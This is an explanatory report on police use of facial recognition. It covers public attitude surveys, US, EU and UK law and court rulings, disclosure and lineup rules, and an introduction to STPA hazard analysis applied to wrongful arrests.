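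Those who want to expand police use argue that good standards can control the risks. ITIF, an American technology policy institute, told the House committee that bans and moratoriums were "misguided" and would make police less effective (*Statement to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform Regarding Facial Recognition*, 2019). The British Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, calls facial recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. Her department is paying for more camera vans while it plans a law specific to facial recognition, a watchdog and compulsory bias testing.

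Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, supports expansion "with a real police officer making the final decision". The experiments on human reviewers show why this safeguard is weaker than it sounds. The Home Office also points to the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, where police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven who were breaking the rules. Critics can point to the other 79 stops, which did not lead to an arrest. Whether those stops were justified depends on how much checking the public wants police to do.

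The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, supports responsible use of facial recognition with effective safeguards in its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026). William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, also welcomes the government's plan. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he calls live facial recognition intrusive and asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality and whether the watchdog will have enough money.

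The government and many of its critics agree that a law and an independent regulator are needed. They disagree about whether police should need outside permission before using facial recognition, and for which crimes.

### The argument that other policing is worse

*Facial Recognition as a Less Bad Option* (2021), by the legal scholar Jane Bambauer, compares facial recognition with what police would do without it, whereas critics usually compare it with no surveillance. Bambauer estimates that only about 20% of violent crimes and 7% of property crimes in the United States lead to prosecution, and says the country relies on long sentences to compensate. She argues that if police caught more offenders, governments could shorten sentences without increasing crime, and that banning a useful detection tool would make this reform harder.

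Bambauer also argues that a face search can invade privacy less than other methods. Detectives who follow a suspect or question informants learn a lot about people's lawful activities. A search that starts with a picture from a crime scene may reveal only a name. It may also reduce favouritism, since police would find it harder to ignore a match to a wealthy or well-connected person than to avoid investigating that person in the first place.

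The privacy argument is strongest for a single retrospective search that returns the right person. It does not work for continuous tracking, and Bambauer excludes mass surveillance from her defence. She also concedes that police still decide which pictures to search and where to look for wanted people.

Bambauer's argument about discretion is weaker. An examiner chose Robert Williams over eight higher-ranked candidates, so the search did not remove human judgement. Officers also choose whom to scan with their phones, and the South Wales records show a large ethnic disparity in those choices. She expects cheap technology to reduce such disparities because police could use it everywhere. That may eventually happen, but London still has too few vans for all the places police might want them.

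Bambauer compares false match rates for facial recognition of under 1% in ideal conditions and under 10% in the field with lineup error rates of 20% or more. These rates measure different tasks. If 1% were the rate per comparison, a search of 24,000 photographs would return about 240 false matches, whereas a witness at a lineup usually sees only a handful of faces. American police also often use a search and a lineup together, so the witness can still make a mistake, and the search can make that more likely. A fair test would compare complete investigations with and without a face search, counting how many offenders and how many innocent people police arrested in each group.

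### What the British public accepts

The Home Office ran a public consultation from December 2025 to February 2026. Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the consultation showed public support for a specific law. Anyone could respond, and people with strong views are more likely to do so, so a consultation is useful for finding objections and possible rules but cannot show what share of the public holds a view.

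The department had already commissioned a survey designed to represent the public. *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports 3,920 usable responses from people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, randomly sampled from a panel recruited by address. Researchers invited extra people from ethnic minorities and South Wales, then weighted the answers to match the population. Weighting made the results only as precise as those from an unweighted random sample of about 2,706 people, but the margin of error for the main result is still roughly two percentage points.

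When asked to what extent they supported or opposed police use of facial recognition overall, 64% of survey respondents supported it and 11% opposed it. Most supporters chose "tend to support" (49% of respondents) rather than "strongly support" (14%).

The researchers then described four uses and asked how acceptable each was. Most of the remaining respondents in the table answered "don't know".

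| Use | Always acceptable | Usually | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective search for a suspect | 36% | 45% | 16% | 1% |
| Live cameras to find vulnerable people | 31% | 35% | 26% | 5% |
| Live cameras to find suspects | 24% | 35% | 29% | 8% |
| Phone check of someone an officer meets | 17% | 32% | 34% | 11% |

The Home Office adds the first three answers together and reports that 88% find live cameras for suspects acceptable. That total includes the 29% who said only "sometimes" and might reject many actual deployments.

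Support for live cameras depended heavily on where they were used. 81% accepted them in airports, 61% in shopping centres and high streets, 55% at festivals and carnivals, and 37% in residential streets. 79% thought them always or usually acceptable in high-crime areas, compared with 36% in low-crime areas. Phone checks were at least usually acceptable to 73% when someone posed a risk of harm, but to only 57% when someone refused to give their details, although that is one of the situations in which officers typically use the app.

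Support for police use of facial recognition was 81% among people who trusted the police completely and 30% among those who did not trust them at all. White people and those aged 55 and over were more likely to support it. Black people, people aged 16 to 34, men, graduates, and lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents were more likely to oppose it. The survey included only 207 black respondents, so a percentage for that group has a margin of error of about seven points even before weighting.

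Seventeen percent of respondents said they would consider avoiding an area or spending less time there if police were using live cameras, and another 4% said they would avoid it completely. Ethnic minority respondents were more likely to give one of these answers. This supports the concern that cameras deter people from using public places, but the answers are about what people expect to do. Counting visitors before and during deployments would show whether people actually stay away.

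### How the questions shape the answers

The survey's descriptions assume that police use the technology properly. In the live camera example, an officer reviews the match before approaching anyone, and in the phone example, the officer has reasonable grounds for the stop. The retrospective example mentions a "potential match" but not that the person sought may be missing from the gallery or that the gallery includes people who were never convicted. Adding an error rate to half the questionnaires, chosen at random, would show how far support depends on people assuming that the system works.

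In January 2025, 49% of respondents chose false identification as a concern and 20% chose bias. Only 25% had heard "a lot" or "a fair amount" about police use of facial recognition, and the public did not learn of the bias in the national database software until eleven months later. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how people would react to the laboratory's results.

Other polls show how much the wording matters. The Home Office's report cites a 2025 survey in which 91% considered facial recognition beneficial for policing, far more than the 64% who said they supported it. Someone can see a benefit and still think the drawbacks outweigh it. In a May 2026 Opinium poll, more than three in five people said they feared facial recognition might wrongly implicate them (McDonald, 2026, *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught*). Concern had not necessarily risen since the Home Office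 survey, because Opinium asked a different question.

The evidence of general support is still fairly solid. A survey for the ICO found that 77% were comfortable with police using the technology to identify suspects after an incident, close to the 81% who told the Home Office that this was always or usually acceptable. POST reports similar results from a survey of more than 2,000 adults that King's College London ran with Liberty in June 2025 (King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*). Liberty campaigns for strict limits, so its involvement makes it less likely that the support just reflects how the Home Office asked its questions.

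Group discussions can explore the conditions behind that support. The Home Office held a public dialogue with under-represented groups as it prepared its plans. In June 2026 the Police Foundation, a policing think tank, spoke to 36 Londoners in three focus groups (*Focus groups on policing and technology*, 2026). Most participants wanted more technology in policing, but only if they considered it effective, proportionate and accountable. Thirty-six people cannot represent London, but a better survey could build on their conditions by asking how many false alerts people would accept for each arrest, and whether their answer would change if most of the people wrongly stopped were from one ethnic group.

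## What the law requires and what courts have decided

Many safeguards on police facial recognition are only police policies. A force can change its policy, and someone harmed by a breach may have no way to enforce the policy. The Kentucky League of Cities' *Facial Recognition* (2023), a model policy for police departments, specifies that a breach can lead only to internal discipline. Legislatures and courts can impose stronger rules on when police may search or arrest, what they must disclose and what an injured person can do afterwards.

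### Permission to search in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches and seizures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, courts recognise a search when the government physically intrudes on a protected area to get information, or when it violates an expectation of privacy that society considers reasonable. Police ordinarily need a warrant for either kind of search.

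In a typical retrospective search, police compare an image of a suspect's face from a shop's camera with a gallery that usually consists of photographs the government already has. The Supreme Court has never decided whether such a search needs a warrant, and detectives in most states can run one without asking a judge.

The constitutional argument is stronger against continuous tracking. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's phone location records, because the records reveal so much about the person's life. Using facial recognition to track people across a city could reveal just as much.

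State legislatures have gone further than the courts. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counts 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions with laws specifically on facial recognition. The Royal Examiner puts the number of states at 15 at the start of 2025. ID Tech's *States Advance Facial Recognition Laws Amid Absence of U.S. Federal Regulation* (2025) reports nearly two dozen, but includes laws on commercial use.

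Montana and Utah were the first states to require a warrant for facial recognition searches, according to Tech Policy Press' *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*. Montana's 2023 law also limits searches to serious crimes and requires notice to defendants. Criminal Legal News' *New Montana Law Bans Warrantless Facial Recognition Surveillance* reports that police there can skip the warrant only if someone faces an imminent threat. Utah already limited searches to serious crimes and added its warrant rule in 2024. That year, Maryland limited searches to a list of serious crimes and required police to notify defendants, but it did not require a warrant.

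Vermont's law is harder to classify. Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition* groups it with laws that limit police use to serious offences and emergencies, while the ACLU of Maryland counts Vermont among more than twenty jurisdictions with bans. Both descriptions can be fair if a law bans police use with a few exceptions.

Warrants restrict live cameras much more than retrospective searches. The Reason Foundation points out that Montana's warrant requirement effectively prohibits real-time recognition, because police cannot get a warrant for every passer-by. A judge usually has little reason to refuse a warrant for a retrospective search. In *The Face of Criminality*, Allison Jones (2026) favours regulating facial recognition through warrants. Warrants would protect innocent people better if the judge also had to consider the quality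 of the probe image and the size of the gallery.

Limiting facial recognition searches to serious crimes reduces the number of searches, and so the number of people police wrongly suspect. But it still allows searches in the cases where a mistake does the most harm, because someone accused of a serious crime is more likely to stay in jail before trial.

Congress has passed no equivalent law. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the Facial Recognition Act in 2022 and again in 2023. It would have required a warrant and barred police from using a match as the only basis for probable cause, but it did not pass. In March 2026 the Trump administration published four pages of recommendations for federal AI legislation. They cover subjects from children's safety to electricity prices and include federal preemption of state AI laws, but they never mention the Fourth Amendment, according to *The Fourth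 Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (The Regulatory Review, 2026).

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is much stricter about live facial recognition than about retrospective searches. It bans police from using "real-time remote biometric identification", which includes live facial recognition, in publicly accessible places. The exceptions cover uses that are strictly necessary to:

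- find missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- find someone suspected of an offence on the Act's list, such as murder or rape, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

Even then, police can look only for specific people, and only in a country whose own law permits it. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

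These rules have applied since 2 February 2025. They would prohibit some common uses of live cameras elsewhere. Police in the Western Australian trial, for instance, used many alerts to check on registered sex offenders, and none of the Act's exceptions covers a routine check on someone not suspected of a new offence.

The Act classes retrospective face searches as high-risk instead of banning them. Police must get approval, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or another authority whose decisions a court can review. They need no approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. A detective with a clear recording of a theft could probably use this exception, so it may cover a large share of ordinary searches.

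Other duties apply even without prior approval. Police cannot run untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. They must record each use in the police file and cannot make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the software's output. Two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, although a country can waive this for law enforcement if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

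The word "solely" creates the same difficulty as the American rule that a match is only a lead. If a detective looks at the two photographs and agrees with the software, the police can say they did not rely solely on its output. The requirement for two reviewers is a better safeguard, provided the second doesn't know what the first decided.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, and in 2026 Parliament and the Council backed a new date of 2 December 2027. The duties on retrospective searches should therefore not apply to European police until then. The Act gives public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into compliance.

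### British rulings on live facial recognition

The UK has no equivalent ban, so British courts have set the limits of live facial recognition mainly by applying general laws on human rights, data protection and equality. The leading case is *Bridges*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over two deployments in Cardiff. He was near the cameras while shopping in December 2017 and while protesting outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist, and the police did not stop him.

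The court ruled against the police on three grounds. Their policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with Bridges's privacy was not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires. Their data protection assessment did not deal properly with the risks to people's rights. They also breached their equality duty, because they had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

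The court did not find that the software was biased, but it held that the police still had to check for bias even though the supplier had kept details of its training data confidential for commercial reasons. A force that buys software therefore cannot simply rely on the supplier's assurances.

The court rejected Bridges's argument that the deployments were disproportionate. It considered the effect on him negligible and did not accept that the same small effect on thousands of other people made the interference much more serious. Critics of mass scanning would dispute that reasoning, because they object mainly to how many people the cameras scan.

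The next major challenge began with a mistaken stop near London Bridge on 23 February 2024, when cameras matched Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, to a picture of his brother. The police asked Thompson to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints, according to the High Court's summary of its judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Inforrm, a media law blog, reports that the brother was on the watchlist while on bail for allegedly causing Thompson grievous bodily harm.

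Thompson brought the case with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who said that live facial recognition could deter people from attending protests. They accepted that police could lawfully use the technology in principle, but argued that the Metropolitan Police's policy gave officers too much freedom to decide why, where and against whom to use it.

On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed their claim. The policy allows live facial recognition only in crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests a particular wanted person is likely to be. It also has rules on watchlists and senior approval. The judges held that these limits together prevented arbitrary decisions and dealt with the faults the Court of Appeal had found in *Bridges*.

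The claimants mainly challenged the rule on crime hotspots. The force divides London into a grid of hexagons and scores each one using three years of crime data. According to Inforrm, a hexagon qualifies as a hotspot if its crime rate is in the top 25% for the local command area. Officers also draw on "operational experience", which the claimants considered too subjective. The court interpreted the phrase to mean the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge, not one officer's hunch.

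The hexagon system gives the public a fair idea of how police choose locations, which was the legal issue. It is weaker evidence that each location needs cameras. Because the test is relative, a quarter of the grid would still count as hotspots if crime fell by half everywhere.

The court reviewed only the policy that the force adopted on 11 September 2024, more than six months after Thompson's stop, and did not decide whether the stop was lawful. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the judges did not consider whether London needs this much live facial recognition.

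The claimants also did not bring a challenge under the equality duty, although that argument had succeeded in *Bridges*. Their lawyers raised the risk that police would use the cameras disproportionately in areas where many ethnic minorities live, but the court was not persuaded that this made the policy unlawful. A later claimant with better evidence on locations and wrong alerts could still bring that case.

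The court also left two practical questions open. It accepted that police might have used the same watchlist at two locations, but treated this as a matter of how they applied the policy, not whether the policy was lawful. It also declined to consider how the policy might apply to permanent cameras because it regarded the question as speculative, although the force now plans to install them.

By May 2026 Thompson had said he intended to appeal. Unless a higher court disagrees, the ruling gives police forces a reasonably clear way to defend a live facial recognition policy, by defining the places and people it covers and requiring senior approval. It doesn't establish that any particular deployment is justified.

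### Grounds for arrest and the Osorio ruling

American police need probable cause to arrest someone, with or without a warrant. Probable cause means enough facts for a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed a crime. This is a lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which a conviction requires, and the Supreme Court has refused to express it as a percentage.

In *Plausible Cause*, the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues that probable cause depends on explanation rather than statistics. Police must be able to explain why the facts suggest that someone committed a crime, and a judge must be able to examine that explanation. On this view, a high similarity score or top ranking cannot establish probable cause by itself, even if the system is usually right, because neither the detective nor the judge can say why it is right in this case.

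In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky applied the probable cause requirement to a facial recognition match. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and he spent time in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year after he showed he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

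Kilmer denied wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the case. He argued in part that he had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. The rule is meant to avoid punishing officers for doing things they could not reasonably have known were illegal. It can be a difficulty for victims of new technology, because earlier courts may not have considered similar facts.

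Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. According to ID Tech, he ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and that Kilmer did not have qualified immunity at this stage. In effect, he did not accept that police needed an earlier ruling about facial recognition to know that they must have probable cause.

An arrest warrant normally makes it harder to sue an officer, because a judge has already approved the arrest. But an officer can lose this protection by deliberately or recklessly leaving out facts that would have changed the judge's decision. Meredith found "good reason" to believe that a fuller account of how Kilmer identified Osorio would have led the judge to refuse the warrant.

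The ruling came early in the case, on a request for dismissal. At that stage, a judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim. Kilmer can still dispute those facts, and the judge has not held him liable. Officers can often appeal immediately when a judge denies them qualified immunity. Other courts may find the reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow one trial judge's decision.

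Police could also easily avoid the ruling if adding a lineup were enough. In *Ahlers v. Schebil* (1999), the federal appeals court covering Kentucky and Michigan held that officers can generally rely on an eyewitness to establish probable cause, unless they have an apparent reason to think the witness is lying or mistaken. A detective who follows a match with a lineup therefore has a much stronger defence than one who relies on the match alone, even though the witness may only have recognised the same resemblance that produced the match.

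Courts could treat a face search as a reason to doubt a witness's lineup identification. Experiments on lineups give this approach some support, especially when the search used a large gallery. But judges usually assess what an officer reasonably knew at the time, and many officers may not know how a search can make a lineup unfair. A clear statutory rule would be more reliable than waiting for courts to adopt this approach.

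British officers who arrest someone without a warrant need reasonable grounds for suspicion and for believing that the arrest is necessary. Suspicion is a low standard, and a face match may help to meet it. The necessity requirement could sometimes provide more protection. In a case like Alvi Choudhury's, a court could ask why officers had to arrest the suspect before checking whether he had been in Milton Keynes.

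### Laws on lineups and arrest warrants

Indiana has a law that addresses unfair lineups. Police who identify a suspect through facial recognition cannot hold a lineup unless they have "other evidence, in addition to the use of facial recognition technology" that the suspect committed the crime, according to the statute as published in Counsel Stack's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026). Argueta and colleagues suggest that such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. They date Indiana's law to 2026, but it took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025).

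The wording leaves a possible gap. The amendments printed in the Indiana General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 141* (2025) show that the original bill required a basis "independent of" facial recognition, but a Senate committee replaced those words with "other evidence, in addition to". A detective who finds the suspect's social media photographs and decides that they also look like the offender could argue that this comparison is "other evidence", though it is hardly independent of the search that led him to the photographs. Indiana courts could close the gap by interpreting the phrase strictly.

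The law also improves lineups in general by requiring police to warn witnesses that the offender may not be present, choose fillers who fit the witness's description, and record how confident the witness is. But Sanford (2025), in *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill*, says the final version omits a rule that the person running the lineup must not know who the suspect is. The February committee version included that rule. Without it, an officer could accidentally influence a witness.

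Choosing lineup fillers who match the description does not fully protect someone police found through a face search, because that person may still look more like the offender than the fillers do. The requirement for other evidence is the more important protection because it can prevent the lineup.

Florida legislators proposed a similar lineup rule in 2026. Their bills, HB 875 and SB 1202, would have required police to have a basis "independent of the use of facial recognition technology", the stricter wording that Indiana's committee had removed. Neither bill received a hearing, according to Right on Crime, a conservative group that campaigns for criminal justice reform. The group cited Robert Dillon's arrest as one of the cases supporting the rule.

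Other states are considering limits at the next stage, when police apply for an arrest warrant. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill on the use of face matches in arrest warrants. In 2024, the ACLU told Maryland's state police that a match followed by a lineup should not be enough for probable cause. No federal rule covers lineups or arrests that follow a face search, so a suspect's protection depends largely on where the investigating police are based.

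### What police must tell judges and defendants

A defendant cannot challenge a face search without knowing it happened, and police can easily describe an identification without mentioning the software. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* gives the example of a report that officers identified a vehicle through a "review of surveillance footage and subsequent investigation". This could be true, but the defence would not know that an algorithm had made the identification, or to ask about its error rate.

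Beau Burgess's case in Florida shows how hard it can be to find out that police used facial recognition. Police suspected him of fraud and theft at an Orlando hotel, and a hotel employee had picked his photograph, a decades-old mugshot, from a lineup. He had a timecard that put him at work 70 miles away. According to Right on Crime, Orlando officials at first denied that police had used facial recognition, but an internal investigation later found that they had. Prosecutors dropped the case.

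The US Constitution already requires prosecutors to give defendants important evidence that favours them, as the Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). It is less clear how much information about a face search the rule covers. A prosecutor might argue that the search only produced a lead and that the trial will rely on a witness instead.

A New Jersey appeals court rejected that approach in *State v. Arteaga* in 2023. Police investigating an armed robbery had sent an image from security footage to New York police, whose facial recognition search identified Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him from photo lineups. His lawyers asked for details including the software's name and error rates, any edits to the probe image, the other candidates and the examiner's qualifications.

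The court ordered prosecutors to disclose this information because the defence needed it to test how police had identified Arteaga. Witnesses had also picked him, but police had put him in the lineup because of the face search. The other candidates could matter just as much; for example, if the software had returned several men with similar scores, Arteaga's lawyers could ask why police had not investigated them.

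New Jersey's highest court extended this protection in June 2026. Under its ruling in *State v. Miles*, prosecutors must tell the defence whenever investigators ran a face search, and explain how they used it. *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026) reports that the court considered some disclosure "necessary to safeguard a defendant's right to a fair trial". EPIC, where Lesley was a clerk, had supported this position in the case.

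The difference between the two rulings matters in practice because Arteaga's lawyers already knew about the search and could ask for details, whereas a duty to disclose every use also helps defendants who would not have known to ask. Maryland and Montana have similar notice requirements, but a bare notice that police used facial recognition is much less informative than the records the court ordered in *Arteaga*.

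Disclosure to the defence usually comes after an arrest, often too late to prevent serious harm. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so prosecutors should disclose a face search before a defendant has to decide on a plea. A misidentification can be caught earlier, when police apply for a warrant, so they should tell the judge about evidence against the match as well as evidence for it.

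On 30 November 2026, Dillon's lawyers filed a proposed new complaint that makes a more serious accusation on this point than his earlier versions did. It alleges that police had contradictory facial recognition findings and did not give them to the judge who signed the arrest warrant (Torpey, 2026, *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested*). If that is true, the judge saw the 93% score but not other facial recognition results that cast doubt on it.

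A judge might reasonably approve a warrant based on a match and an eyewitness but refuse it on learning that another search had pointed to someone else. A standard form could make it harder to leave out such information by requiring police to attach the original probe image and the complete candidate list, and to state what they did to check the suspect's alibi. If an officer left a box blank, the judge would at least have a reason to ask about it.

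### Oversight and remedies

Lawsuits can compensate people and reveal how police made a mistake, but they are slow and expensive, and they help only people who learn why police arrested them. American plaintiffs can sue a city as well as an officer, and a city cannot claim qualified immunity. However, the plaintiff must generally show that a city policy, custom or failure such as inadequate training caused the violation, not just that one detective was careless.

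A lawsuit can still change future practice if the plaintiff asks for more than money. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* reports that Dillon is seeking policy changes as well as damages. Robert Williams obtained both in his settlement with Detroit. However, such a settlement binds only one police department, often for only a few years.

States can also set technical standards in advance. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet allows police to use only algorithms that NIST has evaluated. It also requires a minimum accuracy in all demographic groups, but leaves the percentage blank. NIST tests algorithms without approving them, so an inaccurate algorithm can meet the first requirement. The accuracy minimum means little unless the policy also sets the match threshold and specifies which error rate the minimum applies to.

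The British Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes a statute giving police and other public bodies specific powers and duties. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of existing regulators and monitor compliance. In extreme cases, it could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

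The government also plans a legal code of practice for police and a separate one for businesses. The statute would require facial recognition to be "intelligence led and proportionate", which the Home Office describes as using it only where officers believe wanted people could be present. That could be a weak limit, because London's watchlists are so long that officers could plausibly believe a wanted person might appear on almost any busy street. Requiring evidence about particular people, as the Metropolitan Police's policy does for one of its three permitted uses, would be much stricter.

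Mandatory bias testing would build on the duty that the Court of Appeal recognised in *Bridges*. For retrospective searches, the law would also need to control the match threshold, because otherwise a police force could pass the test at one threshold and search at another.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but says it lacks important details. Besides his questions about proportionality and funding, he asks:

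- which safeguards Parliament will put in the statute and which will be in the code of practice
- who will decide whether a technology works and is acceptable
- what meaningful oversight will involve in practice
- how national technical and operational standards will emerge
- how anyone will enforce compliance by businesses.

The most important choice may be which safeguards to put in the statute and which in the code. A code is easier to update as technology changes, but also easier for a future government to weaken. Basic protections, such as independent oversight and evidence requirements, would be safer in the statute, while technical details like image quality could go in the code. In November 2026 Webster was still waiting for the government to introduce its Police Reform Bill, so none of these safeguards was yet law.

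### Which rules would have prevented which errors

The rules differ considerably in which of the documented mistakes they would have stopped. The table assumes that police would have followed each rule and that any lawsuit allegations a case depends on are true.

| Rule | Example of where it applies | Errors it would probably have prevented | Errors it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
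| Warrant before a search | Montana, Utah | None of the arrests below | Dillon, Williams, Woodruff, Lipps, Osorio |
| Searches only for serious crimes | Maryland, Montana, Utah | Possibly Williams, Lipps and Osorio, depending on the offences covered | Dillon, Woodruff |
| No lineup without other evidence | Indiana | Dillon, Williams and probably Woodruff | Lipps and Osorio, who were not in any known lineup |
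| No arrest on an uncorroborated match | The Kentucky ruling | Osorio | Dillon, Williams and Woodruff, whom witnesses picked |
| Full account to the judge who issues the warrant | Federal constitutional law | Dillon, Osorio | Choudhury, whom police arrested without a warrant |
| Disclosure to the defence | New Jersey | None of the arrests, though it could have ended some cases sooner | All of them at the time of arrest |
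| Clear criteria for live watchlists and locations | England and Wales | None of these cases | Thompson, whom the software confused with his brother |

Thompson's case shows the limits of a rule about discretion. Police can have good reasons for whom they put on a watchlist and where they place cameras, and the software can still flag the wrong person. A rule on how officers check an alert would have helped him more. For example, a force could require officers to accept reasonable proof of identity and to end the stop promptly unless they have another reason to suspect the person.

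Several of the American rules would not have prevented Angela Lipps's arrest. Rules on lineups would not have applied because there was no lineup, and the detective could say that he had corroborated the match by looking at more photographs of her. A serious-crime limit might have prevented the search, but only if it excluded fraud involving thousands of dollars. These rules did not require evidence independent of her face, such as a bank record or phone location that placed her in North Dakota.

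A statute could apply that requirement to every arrest that begins with a face search, whether or not police hold a lineup. It would need to bar police from counting further comparisons of the suspect's appearance as independent evidence. Police may have to detain a dangerous suspect before they can check an alibi, so the statute could make exceptions for emergencies but require the check within a day or two.

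## Hazard analysis of a police facial recognition system

Detroit tightened its rules only after its police had arrested the wrong people. Engineers who build aircraft and power plants use hazard analysis to try to find such problems in advance. The analyst works out how a system could cause harm, even when every part works as designed, and what would have to change to prevent it.

Robert Dillon's arrest suits this approach because no single part of the system clearly failed. The software found a man who resembled the one in the picture, a witness picked the same man, and a judge approved an application that cited both.

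### Reliable parts and safe systems

Engineers call a part reliable if it does what its designers specified. A system is safe if it does not cause losses that people want to prevent. It can be unsafe even if all its parts are reliable.

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground, but the sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. The software treated one of these signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew about the false signals, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements, so the software worked as specified.

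Two older methods focus on failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst lists how each part could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Analysts often estimate a probability for each failure and combine these probabilities.

A simple fault tree for a wrongful arrest might require a reviewer to accept a lookalike (A) and a witness to pick him from a lineup (B). The probability of both is

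*P*(A and B) = *P*(A) × *P*(B given A)

Suppose reviewers accept 20% of lookalikes and witnesses pick 20%. If the mistakes were independent, 4% of lookalikes would get past both checks. But reviewers tend to accept the closest lookalikes, who are also the most likely to fool a witness. If witnesses pick half of the lookalikes reviewers accept, 10% get past both. These numbers are invented, but they show how two checks can be much weaker together than they look separately. An analyst can include this dependence in a fault tree if they notice it.

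System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is meant to make such connections easier to notice. The analyst looks at who makes each decision, what information they have and how the decision could be dangerous. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes STPA as similar to fault tree analysis but broader, because it includes accidents in which nothing fails.

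Leveson and Thomas claim that in all the comparisons so far, STPA has found every cause that the older methods found, along with many others, and at lower cost. They developed the method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations instead of listing the studies. Slides by Kim describe one comparison, in which Japan's space agency tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft. STPA found everything in the agency's fault tree, as well as design flaws and software errors. Leveson and Thomas also co-wrote that study, so it is not independent support.

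### The four steps of STPA

The analyst first decides which losses to prevent. A loss means losing anything that matters to people with a stake in the system, such as a life, money or a reputation. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to assess the ethics of AI systems, also counts loss of fairness.

A hazard is a state of the system that, in the worst conditions, will lead to a loss. Designers or operators must be able to control it. The engineers of a nuclear plant, for example, cannot control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint. If the hazard is two aircraft flying too close together, the constraint is that they must stay a minimum distance apart.

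Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and describing each as a condition of the whole system. By their definition, "brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard. Analysts who start by listing component failures may overlook accidents in which no component fails.

In the second step, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. A controller can be a person, a computer or an organisation. Its commands, called control actions, go down the diagram, and feedback about the results comes back up. Each controller has a process model, its current picture of the situation. Thomas (2024) explains that false feedback gave the Mars lander's computer a process model in which the spacecraft had already landed.

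An arrow on the diagram represents a command, but the recipient may not obey it. A detective can disregard a policy, just as a pilot can disregard air traffic control in an emergency.

In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and looks for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four types of unsafe control action, shown here with an aircraft's automatic brakes:

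- The controller does not act when it should (the brakes stay off after landing).
- It acts when it should not, or by the wrong amount (the brakes come on during take-off).
- It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order (the brakes come on long after touchdown).
- It stops too soon or continues too long (the brakes release before the aircraft has slowed down).

The analyst must include an unsafe action even if a safeguard already exists. Pilots can brake by hand if the automatic brakes fail, but they might not react in time. For the same reason, an analyst of a police system cannot dismiss false matches just because a person will check them.

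The last step is to explain why a controller might act unsafely, or why a safe command might have no effect. Missing feedback is a common reason. At the University of Graz in Austria, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly when it brakes to a stop, but the simulator did not reproduce this, so the pilots pressed harder and longer than they would have in an aircraft. Adding the dip to the simulator would give pilots the feedback they need, which stronger pedals would not.

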